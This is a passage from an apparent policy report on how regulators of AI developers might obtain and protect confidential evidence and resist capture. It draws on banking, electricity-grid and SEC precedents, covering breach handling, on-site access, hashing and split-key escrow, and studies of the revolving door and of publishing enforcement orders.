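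Confidentiality promises are weakest when a model has hurt many people. An agency can forbid its employees to talk, but it can't bind a legislature that has the power to demand documents, and it will struggle to persuade legislators that injured people should not see the evidence. A developer should expect a confidential report on such a case to come out eventually. A regulator could limit the damage by keeping technical details that might help an attacker in a separate annex, so that the rest could be published.

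### When firms stop sending data

The OCC breach also led JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) to pause electronic information sharing with the agency in April 2025, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). The banks worried that a connection to the OCC might endanger their own networks.

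SIFMA and the other associations later confirmed that banks had disconnected from the OCC and stopped transferring sensitive files. While headquarters was investigating, some of the agency's examiners still expected banks to send material through the usual channels. Banks risked breaking their own security rules if they complied, or annoying the person who would set their next rating if they refused.

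The banks didn't deny that the OCC was entitled to the records, and examiners could in principle still read them at the bank. No public evidence shows how much supervision suffered. But the episode shows that a regulator that can't protect data may have trouble collecting it, even from firms legally required to supply it. The effect could be worse in AI, where most American officials have no clear right of access and a single developer's refusal would prevent them from seeing a large part of the industry.

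The associations wanted agencies to suspend their requests for information whenever a breach occurs. The OCC took months to review its emails, and a suspension that long would give a firm plenty of time to hide a serious problem. It would be better for the rules to specify in advance that officials will switch to reading records at the firm after a breach.

### What the banking agencies promised in 2026

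In July 2026 the three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) announced how they would handle the records that would do the most harm if leaked. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (where hired hackers try to break in), technical details of particular security weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior executives.

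At the start of an examination, examiners tell the bank that it may identify such records. They then discuss each claim with management and choose how to protect the material. Examiners can read it at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. If the bank disagrees with the examiner, it can raise the matter with the agency.

After reading a document by one of these methods, the examiners can still take a copy for the supervisory record if they decide they need it and their superiors approve. A redacted or summary version is sometimes enough, if it meets legal requirements. The agencies have therefore changed their normal practice for the most dangerous material but kept their right to it.

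The agencies also promised to tell banks about breaches within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) counts the 72 hours from discovery, but under the statement itself, they start only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a breach has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed its email breach on 12 February 2025, and on 14 April, 61 days later, it was still working out whose information the hackers had read. Under the statement's terms, the 72 hours might still not have begun for some banks by that date.

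Banks have to meet a stricter standard than their regulators. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that a formal rule gives banks 36 hours to report a serious breach to their regulators, while the regulators made their own promise in a document that nobody can enforce. An agency also can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and in September an inspector general found weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve identifies and resolves security incidents, according to *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight* (Volkova, 2026).

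An AI law could set a fairer deadline by requiring the regulator to warn every developer whose material might be affected, within 72 hours of confirming a break-in, and to send details as it learned them. Some developers would receive false alarms. But a developer that knew hackers might have a description of its monitor's blind spots could start fixing them at once, and an unnecessary fix is a small problem compared with learning of the break-in two months late.

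### What the industry wants to keep

The American Bankers Association welcomed the agencies' willingness to let material stay on banks' own systems "whenever possible", as ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) reported. The same month, the association and eight other trade associations proposed more detailed practices in SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026).

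The associations describe three ways of sharing information. Direct transfer means sending copies to the regulator's systems, usually by uploading them to its website. Firm-controlled access lets officials read the records on the firm's premises or systems without taking a copy, for example through an application that logs each viewing and blocks downloads. In an oral briefing, the firm explains the matter without supplying documents, though the official's notes still need protecting.

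The associations want firm-controlled access to become normal for most sensitive records. They have a good argument, because a regulator holds many firms' secrets, so a hacker could get more from it than from any one firm. The idea is also old, and regulators have imposed it on others. Until 2020, the Federal Reserve let a bank's outside lawyers and accountants read confidential supervisory information only on the bank's premises, without keeping copies.

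The associations argue, however, that regulators should have no access at all to succession plans, legally privileged advice, or firms' most sensitive security data, including penetration test results and detailed network diagrams. In one part of their paper, they exclude security data only where it "would pose significant operational risks if exploited". Almost any useful penetration test would meet that condition, and the firm would decide whether it did.

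In SIFMA's press release *For Examiner Eyes Only*, the associations defend such limits by arguing that examiners often don't need the fine detail. This is sometimes true. An examiner can check that a bank has repaired a server without knowing the server's internet address. But if a bank withholds the results of a penetration test, the examiner has to trust the bank's own summary of how well its defences worked. That summary could leave out a successful attack, and the examiner would have no way to find out.

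An equivalent rule in AI would remove the most important evidence. The logs of the developer's 34 test attacks might show an attacker how to get through, but an official would also look there for the six discarded runs. The associations themselves allow firm-controlled access to banks' AI models and validation records. An AI regulator should insist on at least that much access to every record that supports a safety claim.

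The proposed precautions can also make checking harder without blocking it. The associations suggest giving officials screenshots instead of working files, and samples instead of whole data sets. An official can't search a screenshot for missing runs, and a firm that picks the sample can leave out the worst cases. Officials working on a developer's premises would need to search the complete logs and run their own analysis, using software that both sides had inspected. This would keep most of the security benefit, which comes from leaving the data where it is.

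Part of the risk of leaks comes from regulators asking for too much information. According to the associations' 2025 letter, bank staff reported an average of about 100 requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated requests from other agencies. These figures come from the industry, but cutting duplicates would still reduce the number of copies without hiding anything from examiners.

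### The electricity industry's evidence lockers

The electricity industry has tried both keeping evidence on site and putting it in special storage. After the attack in California, it adopted a standard for protecting its most important substations. To prove it complied, a company had to show auditors which substations mattered most and how an attacker might damage them. The standard originally required companies to keep all this evidence at their own facilities, so auditors had to go there to read it.

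In 2021 NERC, which enforces the grid's security standards, introduced a secure evidence locker. A company uploads its evidence to an isolated system, which encrypts the files on arrival and keeps them apart from other companies' files. Auditors can read the files inside the locker but can't take them out, and they record their findings in a separate system. NERC makes no backups and deletes the evidence when it no longer needs it. A company can also build its own locker to NERC's specifications.

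In 2022 FERC approved NERC's request to drop the rule that substation evidence must stay on site. NERC considered the evidence locker safe enough, and the rule had made remote audits impossible. This is a useful precedent because the regulators relaxed the stricter arrangement after trying it for several years, even though the material could help someone cause a blackout.

A central locker still holds copies of evidence outside the company, and a hacker who got in could read evidence from every company under audit at the time. But unlike the OCC's mailboxes, it would not contain years of old correspondence. The locker suits an audit with a clear end better than continuing supervision, which needs old evidence for comparison.

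### What an examiner can prove without a copy

An examiner who reads a record at the firm without keeping a copy may later have to prove what it contained. Suppose that in March an examiner sees a log showing that six attacks got through a developer's safeguards. In September, criminals use the model to cause serious harm, and the developer produces a log showing only one successful attack. The examiner has notes, but the developer's lawyers can argue that the examiner misread the screen or was looking at a different test. The federal banking agencies promise that examiners will have access "at all times during an examination", but this dispute would arise after the examination had ended.

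Handwritten notes have some value as evidence, especially if two officials took them separately. The developer would also take a serious risk by changing the log, since destroying evidence or lying to a federal investigator can be a crime. But someone would first have to prove that the log had changed. The table compares several ways to do that.

| Arrangement | What a hacker could steal from the regulator | What the official can prove later | Main weakness |
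|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | The full record | Exactly what the firm supplied | Every copy can leak |
| Firm-controlled access alone | The official's notes | Only what the notes support | The firm can change or delete the record |
| The same, with a hash | Notes and a string of characters | Whether a file produced later is the same one | The hash can't restore a deleted file |
| Escrow, with a readable copy held by a third party | The official's notes | The full text, if the third party releases it | The third party becomes a target |
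| Sealed copy with a split key | An unreadable file and one part of its key | The full text, once two keyholders agree | Needs an honest keyholder outside both sides |

The access logs that the trade associations recommend can prove that an official opened a file at a particular time, but not what the file contained. They may be more useful as evidence against the regulator, because an official who had opened a file describing a disabled filter couldn't later deny knowing about it. The regulator should therefore keep its own copy of the logs.

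The developer can also see from the logs what interests the official. If the official opens the records of all six crashed runs, the developer can guess the next question and prepare its engineers before the interviews. A partial remedy is to let only the developer's security staff see the logs, and forbid them to share what they see with the team under review unless they suspect misuse. It would be safer for a third party to keep the logs and alert the developer only to suspicious behaviour, such as an official opening thousands of unrelated files at night.

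Hashing each file with a secret key takes almost no effort. The official must calculate the hash with the regulator's own software, from the same file shown on the screen, because the developer could otherwise supply the hash of a different file. In September the official could then show that the developer's new log was not the one from March, but couldn't prove from the hash alone that the original log had listed six successful attacks. If the developer claimed to have lost the file, the official would again have to rely on notes.

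To deal with missing files, the law could require the developer to keep every file that an official had hashed. If the developer couldn't produce a matching file, a court would presume that the official's notes were right. This would sometimes punish an innocent developer whose server had failed, but companies can easily make backups and should bear the consequences if they don't.

Escrow protects directly against deletion because a third party, such as a court or a specialised company, keeps a copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. However, a single escrow agent serving every developer would hold the same valuable collection that made the regulator a target.

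A firm can avoid giving outsiders a readable copy by sealing the file and splitting the key. The official watches the developer encrypt the file, checks that the hash of the original matches, and takes the encrypted copy. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 then divides the key into three shares. Any two shares can rebuild the key, but one alone reveals nothing about it. The regulator, the developer and a court could each hold one share.

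The idea can be shown with a straight line on a graph. Suppose the secret is 7, the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right. Its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and each holder receives one of these points. If the regulator has the first point and the court has the third, together they can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 a step, so it must start at 7. The regulator can't work out the secret alone, because a line through one point can start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides even partial clues.

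A hacker who broke into the regulator's systems would find an encrypted file and one share of the key, which could not open the file by itself. The developer could not block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, because the regulator and the court could open the file without it. The regulator could not open the file alone and would have to give the court or the developer a reason. This protection could still fail if a hacker broke into the systems of two of the three parties holding shares, or if a judge approved every request without reading it.

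Officials could keep sealed copies of only the files that support their most important findings and take hashes of the rest, since one hash can cover a folder with millions of transcripts. But nobody knows in advance which file will matter after an accident. Sealing a random selection of the other files would help a little, though officials would have to rely mostly on the developer's duty to preserve the remainder.

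Leaving records with the firm also means that the public cannot request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that privately held data are not agency records merely because an agency has the right to obtain them. If officials read a developer's test logs on its premises and took only notes, nobody could get the logs from the agency through FOIA, even decades later, and Congress would have to demand them from the developer. A law that relied on firm-controlled access should therefore require the developer to keep the records until a fixed date and then either publish them or explain to the regulator why they must stay secret.

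## Whether confidential supervision makes regulators lenient

A regulator can keep a developer's information confidential and still do too little about the problems it reveals. Suppose an official learns that a developer left six test attacks out of its safety report. The developer says its software crashed during all six, and the official gives the developer six months to investigate. The model stays on the market, and nobody outside the company and the regulator knows about the decision.

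The official may hope to work for the company. She may know too little about the software to challenge the explanation. After a year among the engineers, she may now share their view that such crashes are routine. Her superiors may have told her that the government wants no delay. The software may also really have crashed, in which case she may be right to wait.

### How secrecy could encourage leniency

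The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that industries often capture their regulators and shape the rules for their own benefit. Secrecy could make this easier. If an official gives a company six months' grace and later takes a job there, outsiders will see her new job but not the grace period. Independent engineers can't dispute the company's explanation of any crashes because they have never heard it. The official will hear few objections to it, since she can discuss it only with her colleagues and the company's staff.

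An agency's leaders can also make supervision more lenient without changing any published rule, by telling staff to raise fewer problems or by demanding more proof before they approve a penalty. Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), calls this "stealth deregulation". Tarullo is a Harvard law professor who helped run bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017.

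Secrecy may sometimes make officials tougher. An official who asks for a delay in private doesn't have to defend the request against a public campaign by the company, and the company can give in without embarrassment.

Leniency alone doesn't prove capture, even when the circumstances look bad. In 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and the SEC's head of enforcement, Richard Walker, took a job at the bank a few months later. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cautions that such anecdotes are suggestive but don't prove that regulators neglect their duties. To prove capture, one would have to show that the agency treated the bank more gently than similar firms that hired none of its officials, and that ignorance, orders from above or honest judgement couldn't explain the difference.

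### What supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a good test of whether regulators act on confidential information. After the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published many of the confidential letters and rating reports it had sent the bank. Outsiders could then compare what the supervisors had known with what they had done, which confidentiality normally prevents.

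The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and its customers were mostly start-ups and technology companies. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-term, government-backed bonds. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose by much more than that in 2022. At market prices, the bank's assets were worth about $3 billion less than it owed, but it reported $15 billion of capital because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it said it would keep.

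Supervisors had access to all of this, and stock-market analysts knew about the bond losses too. The bank had also given up its protection against rising interest rates and gone most of a year without a chief risk officer.

According to Tarullo, the files show that supervisors concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and paid little attention to whether it had enough. Nothing in the published documents suggests that they understood how serious the bond losses were, or that depositors in one industry might all need their money at once. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the quality of the bonds had reassured the supervisors. The government will repay such bonds in full when they mature, but a bank that has to sell them early can still lose money.

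Supervisors were also slow to act on problems they did notice. In July 2022 the bank didn't have enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals it forecast over 30 days in a crisis. Supervisors took no action, apparently because they accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than "real". When the bank's models gave worrying results, managers changed the assumptions instead of the investments, and supervisors didn't respond quickly or firmly. A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had pointed to a possible cash problem, but nobody followed it up.

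On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

The files don't explain why the supervisors held back. They consist mostly of what the agency sent to the bank and contain little about discussions among officials, so a junior supervisor may have raised concerns and been overruled. The public record is consistent with supervisors who depended on the bank's own explanations and lacked expertise, and with leaders who made it hard to start formal action. Tarullo cites no evidence that anyone was lenient toward the bank in the hope of working there.

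### Careers inside the agency

Tarullo doubts that regulators' hopes of a bank job explain much leniency in general, since banks have good reason to hire rigorous people rather than obliging ones. He gives more weight to career incentives inside the agency.

An agency's leaders can't watch every examination, so they give supervisors a list of priorities. A supervisor who works through the list has done what her superiors asked. If she spends a month on a danger that isn't on it, she may neglect something that is, and her superiors may dismiss her concern anyway. If the bank learns that they dismissed it, it may stop taking her seriously. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they typically told him that a bank's failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of ignoring the leaders' priorities are immediate.

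The list can therefore weaken supervision even when the leaders want it to be strict. An official who had to check eight named safeguards at an AI developer might test each one carefully but never ask whether some users' traffic bypassed all of them.

Political pressure adds to the problem, because hardly anyone campaigns for stricter bank supervision in good times. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, as did members of Congress from both parties, who complained at a hearing that September that the guidance would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Timothy Long, the chief bank examiner at the OCC, said afterwards that it is hard to "tell people to stop lending" in a boom.

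This pressure may now become more direct. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court in June 2026 struck down the limits on the president's power to remove the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though it may not apply to the Federal Reserve. An official whom the president can dismiss at will has a strong reason to follow the government's wishes, and the public may not notice this when supervision is confidential.

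Tarullo also warns against judging supervision by its failures, because nobody writes a report when supervisors quietly persuade a bank to change course. A decision that looks foolish after a collapse may have been reasonable at the time, and the officials who review it may want to protect colleagues. He still concludes that the weaknesses are structural, partly because the Federal Reserve criticised itself for much the same faults after 2008 and again after 2023.

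### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares examiners at thousands of ordinary banks, which avoids the bias of looking only at failures. Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks and use the same ratings, from 1 (best) to 5. A bank can't choose who comes next, and there is no reason for it to be in worse condition whenever the federal examiners arrive. A consistent difference between their ratings must therefore come from the examiners or from how banks prepare for them.

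The researchers had confidential ratings from 1996 to 2010. If federal and state examiners had applied the same standard, each would have made about half of the rating changes.

| Agencies taking turns | Share of downgrades made by the federal agency | Share of upgrades made by the federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the sample | 62% | 45% |

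The difference was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when a federal agency was in charge. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so the ratings probably understate how much the two standards differed.

The table doesn't show which regulators were right, but later events suggest that the states were too lenient. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to end up rated 4 or 5. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that strictness reduced lending, although Correia and colleagues, who used the same alternation, did. These findings don't prove that leniency caused the failures. In the version published in 2014, Agarwal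 and colleagues claim only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation, which they had stated as a fact in the draft.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the causes of the states' leniency and found that the local economy was the most important. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider, presumably because state officials were reluctant to put local jobs and lending at risk. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. Corruption convictions of public officials were not clearly related to leniency.

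The prospect of a bank job didn't explain the pattern either. States whose examiners more often left for financial firms were stricter. The researchers treat these departures as a sign that the examiners were good at their work. But then the departure rate reflects both examiners' ability and their temptation to go easy on future employers, and a large effect of ability could hide a smaller effect of temptation.

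The gap was also smaller at banks with publicly traded shares. Public information may have made it harder for a state examiner to overlook a problem, or easier for an inexperienced one to spot it. Either effect would support the worry about secrecy. But the difference could also arise because privately held banks are more likely to have local owners, whom state officials may want to please.

### Examiners who leave for banks

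In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, tested more directly whether banks reward lenient regulators with jobs. They collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for a US banking regulator. They reasoned that if banks do reward leniency this way, fewer officials should leave for the private sector when and where regulators are issuing many severe penalties.

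Instead, slightly more officials left the regulators at those times, and many more people joined. The researchers suggest that officials learn complicated rules at the agency and then sell that knowledge to banks that need it. On this view, the revolving door encourages complicated or strict regulation more than lenient regulation.

The researchers admit that this test is "naïve", and it has two serious weaknesses. It doesn't connect any official's decisions with that person's next employer, so a few examiners could have done favours for future employers without affecting the totals. The sample also includes all kinds of employees. About 60% of the CVs came from people who had worked at the Federal Reserve, which has roughly 22,000 staff. By Tarullo's count, only about 3,700 of them worked in supervision in 2022. Many of the moves in the data may therefore involve economists or computer technicians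 who never examined a bank.

Later work partly supports the idea that banks hire former officials for their knowledge. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, measures of its risk fell and it did more to manage risk. Firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced the appointment, according to the journal's summary of the paper. Investors might have valued the new executive's skill or expected favours from the agency. The fall in risk suggests skill, but it doesn't show how the executive had treated the firm while still a regulator.

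The clearest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from outside banking. In a column republished by Naked Capitalism (2018), researchers reported that US patent examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered patent quality. They concluded that capture was the most likely explanation. Bank examiners may not behave the same way, since they usually work in teams, while patent examiners make many decisions alone.

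But the patent study was possible because patents are public and name the examiner. Outsiders can't match bank ratings with examiners' later jobs, and Tarullo notes that most studies using confidential ratings come from researchers affiliated with a banking agency. The lack of evidence of favours in banking is therefore less reassuring than it would be if independent researchers could look for them. An AI regulator could let outside researchers match its officials' decisions with their later employers, provided they published only totals.

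### The complaint that supervisors do too much

Banks make the opposite complaint, that confidentiality lets supervisors demand too much. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but a supervisor can press for much the same change in a private letter. A bank that refuses risks a worse rating, and it can't publish the letter to show that the demand was unreasonable.

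Tarullo accepts that supervisors sometimes insist on their own idea of "best practice" when a bank's method works equally well, or criticise small faults to show their superiors that they are busy. He blames the same lists of priorities that cause them to miss new dangers. An agency can therefore make many trivial demands of a bank and still overlook the problem that will destroy it, so the number of demands is a poor measure of how strict the agency is.

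The banking agencies have largely sided with the banks since 2025. The Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank with deficient governance and controls can still count as "well managed" if its capital and cash are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for this approach, since supervisors there paid too much attention to procedures. But the bank's reported capital was well above the minimum, and one of the best warnings was a faulty procedure, the changed assumptions in its models, so supervisors need to examine procedures as well as finances.

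Secrecy hides a supervisor's lenient mistakes more than the harsh ones. A bank can complain about harsh treatment to the agency's leaders, a court or a friendly member of Congress. When a supervisor is too lenient, the bank has no reason to complain and the public doesn't know. An agency that judged its staff by the complaints it received would gradually make them more lenient, even if they made both mistakes equally often at first.

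### Why the risk may be greater with AI developers

An AI regulator would oversee far fewer firms than a banking regulator does. An examiner who upsets one bank can apply for jobs at thousands of others. If five developers employed most of the people who could test a model for deception, an official who upset two of them would lose a large share of her potential employers. She would have a reason to avoid upsetting developers even if none of them offered her anything in return for leniency.

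With so few firms, officials would also find it harder to recognise an unusual excuse. A bank examiner who hears that a loss is a technicality can check how other banks treated similar losses. If only one developer uses a particular monitoring system, an official may have nobody to ask except the people who built it.

Scarce expertise is probably a bigger problem than regulators' hope of a job in industry. It contributed to the failure at Silicon Valley Bank, and Agarwal and colleagues found stricter ratings where states spent more on training. The historian Sean Vanatta, in a paper described by Legal History Blog (2023), finds that US bank supervisors recruited competent staff at low pay by offering the prospect of a banking career. AI developers pay so well that a government might have to recruit in the same way, unless it exempted its specialists from normal salary limits.

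States charge fees to the banks they examine, as New York's new AI office will charge developers. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge state banks for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay higher fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the fees may not be the reason. If five developers paid equal shares, the AI office would lose a fifth of its income when one left the market. A legislature could reduce the risk that fees make the office lenient by fixing the charge in advance and guaranteeing the office's budget if a developer left.

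The finding about unemployment may be the most worrying one for state AI laws. California is home to several leading developers and benefits from their taxes and jobs. Its officials may find it harder than New York's to demand an expensive delay, particularly in a recession. A national regulator would depend less on one local economy, but it might be lenient with developers because its government wanted to stay ahead of other countries.

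### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A regulator could move its own examiners between firms every few years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. The nuclear inspectors' seven-year limit has the same purpose. None of the banking studies tests this directly, because the rotation Agarwal and colleagues studied was between agencies. A new examiner would probably see some things differently, since Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners were consistently harsher than others. But the agency loses knowledge of the firm with each move, and that knowledge takes longer to replace when few people understand the technology. An incoming examiner could work beside the outgoing one for a few months and reopen some of the problems the team had closed.

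Cooling-off periods make former officials wait before joining a firm they supervised. US law imposes a one-year wait on some bank examiners. Lucca and colleagues mention this rule but don't measure its effect, and their data suggest that a broad ban would make it harder for regulators to recruit skilled staff. About 88% of people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later. People with postgraduate degrees left about two years sooner than others. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told PBS that shutting the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a supply of talent.

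The patent study is the best argument for a narrow ban on officials joining firms they have recently examined. Such a ban would also protect secrets, as the case of Rohit Bansal and Goldman Sachs shows. In AI, however, an official who had examined four of the five main developers would have almost nowhere left to work. The regulator could pay these officials their full salary until the ban ended, and the expense would be small compared with the harm of losing the best applicants.

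A second agency can correct the first one's leniency, but this can work less well when the two take turns. Before the mid-1990s, many state-chartered banks faced federal and state examiners at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision didn't change, and found that ratings became more lenient once the agencies started taking turns. The stricter federal examiners had less influence when they came only every other time, and state examiners reversed some of their downgrades.

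Two agencies can also delay each other. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008, and congressional investigators largely blamed delays caused by disagreement between its two regulators. Firms can seek a more lenient regulator, too. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal agency in 2007 to avoid closer scrutiny. Two AI regulators should therefore examine the same developer at the same time, with equal access to its records. Either should be able to order an urgent repair, and the developer should not be able to choose between them.

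Reviewers from outside the examination team would be cheaper than a second agency. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up a committee of economists, financial market specialists and supervisors of different banks to oversee the supervision of the largest banks. Members can raise a concern informally before they are sure of it, so a mistake does less harm to their careers. Tarullo thinks this makes the committee better at finding new dangers, but he can't show how much it has helped. Some participants told him it had become rigid. The agency also couldn't supply enough experts to oversee thousands of smaller banks this way. An AI regulator would have only a few developers to cover, so it could staff such a committee more easily.

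Outside reviewers are of little use if the supervisory team can ignore their warnings, as happened with the one about Silicon Valley Bank's cash. The regulator should set a deadline for answering each warning and record who decided to take no action. After the 2023 failures, the Government Accountability Office suggested a similar procedure for supervisors who want stronger action against a bank. Such a procedure wouldn't make officials braver, but investigators could later find out whether a junior official had been right.

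Tarullo's most ambitious suggestion, which he calls speculative, is to give part of this work to AI. A system trained on confidential supervisory records could flag unusual risks at every bank, and supervisors would have to report in writing what they did about each one. Career concerns wouldn't influence the system, though the leaders could still tell staff to dismiss its warnings. A regulator of AI developers would face an additional difficulty, since the best system might come from a developer it supervised. It could run the same records through models from two rival developers on its own computers, and have officials investigate anything that only one model flagged.

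## What publication does that confidential access does not

Second agencies and outside committees can make a supervisor less lenient, but the public still can't see what any of them decided. The closest thing to a direct test of publishing such decisions is FIRREA, a US law of August 1989. It made bank regulators publish their final enforcement orders, which they had generally kept secret, while examination reports and ratings stayed confidential. The FDIC had proposed the same change in 1985. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the agency received supported the proposal, according to *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019).

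### Bank regulators before and after 1989

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the published version of that draft, compares the secret orders with the public ones. Secret orders are hard to find, and the researchers' Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests failed. But when a regulator lifted an old order after August 1989, it had to publish a notice with the bank's name and the order's original date. The 2019 draft used these notices to study 1,105 banks that received a first order between 1985 and 1997, along with 920 banks of similar size in the same counties that had received none. The researchers later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 found in the National Archives.

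Once their orders became public, regulators issued more of them, acted sooner and relied more on publicly available figures. A pre-publication version of Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that, before the law made orders public, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th percentile, compared with 1.75 times afterwards. The orders also became 46% longer and harder to read, with more boilerplate, so the public learned less from each one than its length suggests.

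Uninsured deposits fell at banks that received public orders, especially when newspapers covered the orders. Some of the fall may have happened because the banks chose to shrink. The banks' capital and loan quality improved, but those that failed did so sooner, by almost nine months in the version that Chicago Booth describes. Closing a hopeless bank early can save the insurance fund money, but some of these banks might have survived if their depositors had stayed.

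The method may exaggerate the effect on failures. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would have left no notice for the researchers to find in the 1990s. The sample of secret orders therefore over-represents banks that survived for a while. The archive records reduce this problem, but they cover only two years.

The savings-and-loan crisis is the most obvious rival explanation for the increase in orders. Hundreds of mortgage lenders failed in the years around 1989, and regulators would have issued more orders in a crisis anyway. In the 2019 draft, the researchers repeated the comparison using public orders from 1994 to mid-1998, after the worst of the crisis had passed, and found similar results. In the published paper, they also found that competition from savings institutions doesn't explain the change.

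Other reforms are harder to rule out. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Changes Resulting from FIRREA and FDICIA*, the 1989 law also gave supervisors explicit authority to restrict a bank's growth or make it pay restitution. A 1991 law then required them to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels, which could explain why they paid more attention to published figures. Both laws still applied in the later period.

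The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from counties where local newspapers had high circulation. Regulators there were 40% more likely to issue orders than during the years of secrecy, and they acted 31% faster. The new powers applied in every county, so they don't easily explain this pattern, and publicity probably caused at least part of the change.

Earlier action would be welcome in AI, but the reliance on public figures could be a drawback. An official whose decisions are public may act quickly on a failure already in the news and neglect a broken monitor that only she has seen. Confidential access would then do little to fix the problems it is best at revealing.

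Public orders also let outsiders watch the regulators over time. *US bank regulators' enforcement actions fell over last decade, study says* (Roland, 2026) describes a study by Aaron Klein that the Brookings Institution published in July 2026. The three federal agencies averaged 341 enforcement actions a year in 2017–2019 and 263 in 2023–2025, according to Banking Dive, and the Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. Outsiders can't tell from these counts whether regulators became more lenient or banks behaved better. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* points out, supervisors publish the final action but not the findings behind it.

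### Publicity where there are no depositors

Bank orders are an imperfect guide to AI because depositors can respond to them with a run. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provides a test without that problem. In June 2004 it announced that it would publish the letters in which its staff question companies about their filings. Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian, in Duke University's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024), used computer logs to track which filings SEC staff opened. After the change, staff opened more filings, read a larger share of the documents in each, and finished their reviews sooner.

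SEC staff can open a document without understanding it, and a 2002 law had already told the SEC to review companies more often, which may explain part of the increase in documents opened. But the increase was larger for companies whose letters were likely to attract public attention, which suggests that staff expected people to read the letters. An AI regulator that logged its officials' access to developers' files could run the same test on itself.

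Publicity can also change the behaviour of employers that the regulator never visits, whereas a confidential warning reaches only the employer that receives it. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared similar cases on either side of the cutoff and found that a single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

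The effect depended on workers, since employers improved only where they faced a threat of union action, according to the American Economic Association. Customers can play a similar role. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (2020) reports that after a US agency published complaints about mortgages, banks with many complaints improved faster, mainly in counties with more competition and more sophisticated consumers. AI developers compete for engineers and business customers, who might react to bad news about safety. But a regulator overseeing five developers can inspect them all, so it would gain less from deterrence than an agency overseeing millions of workplaces.

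### Why economists disagree about publishing findings

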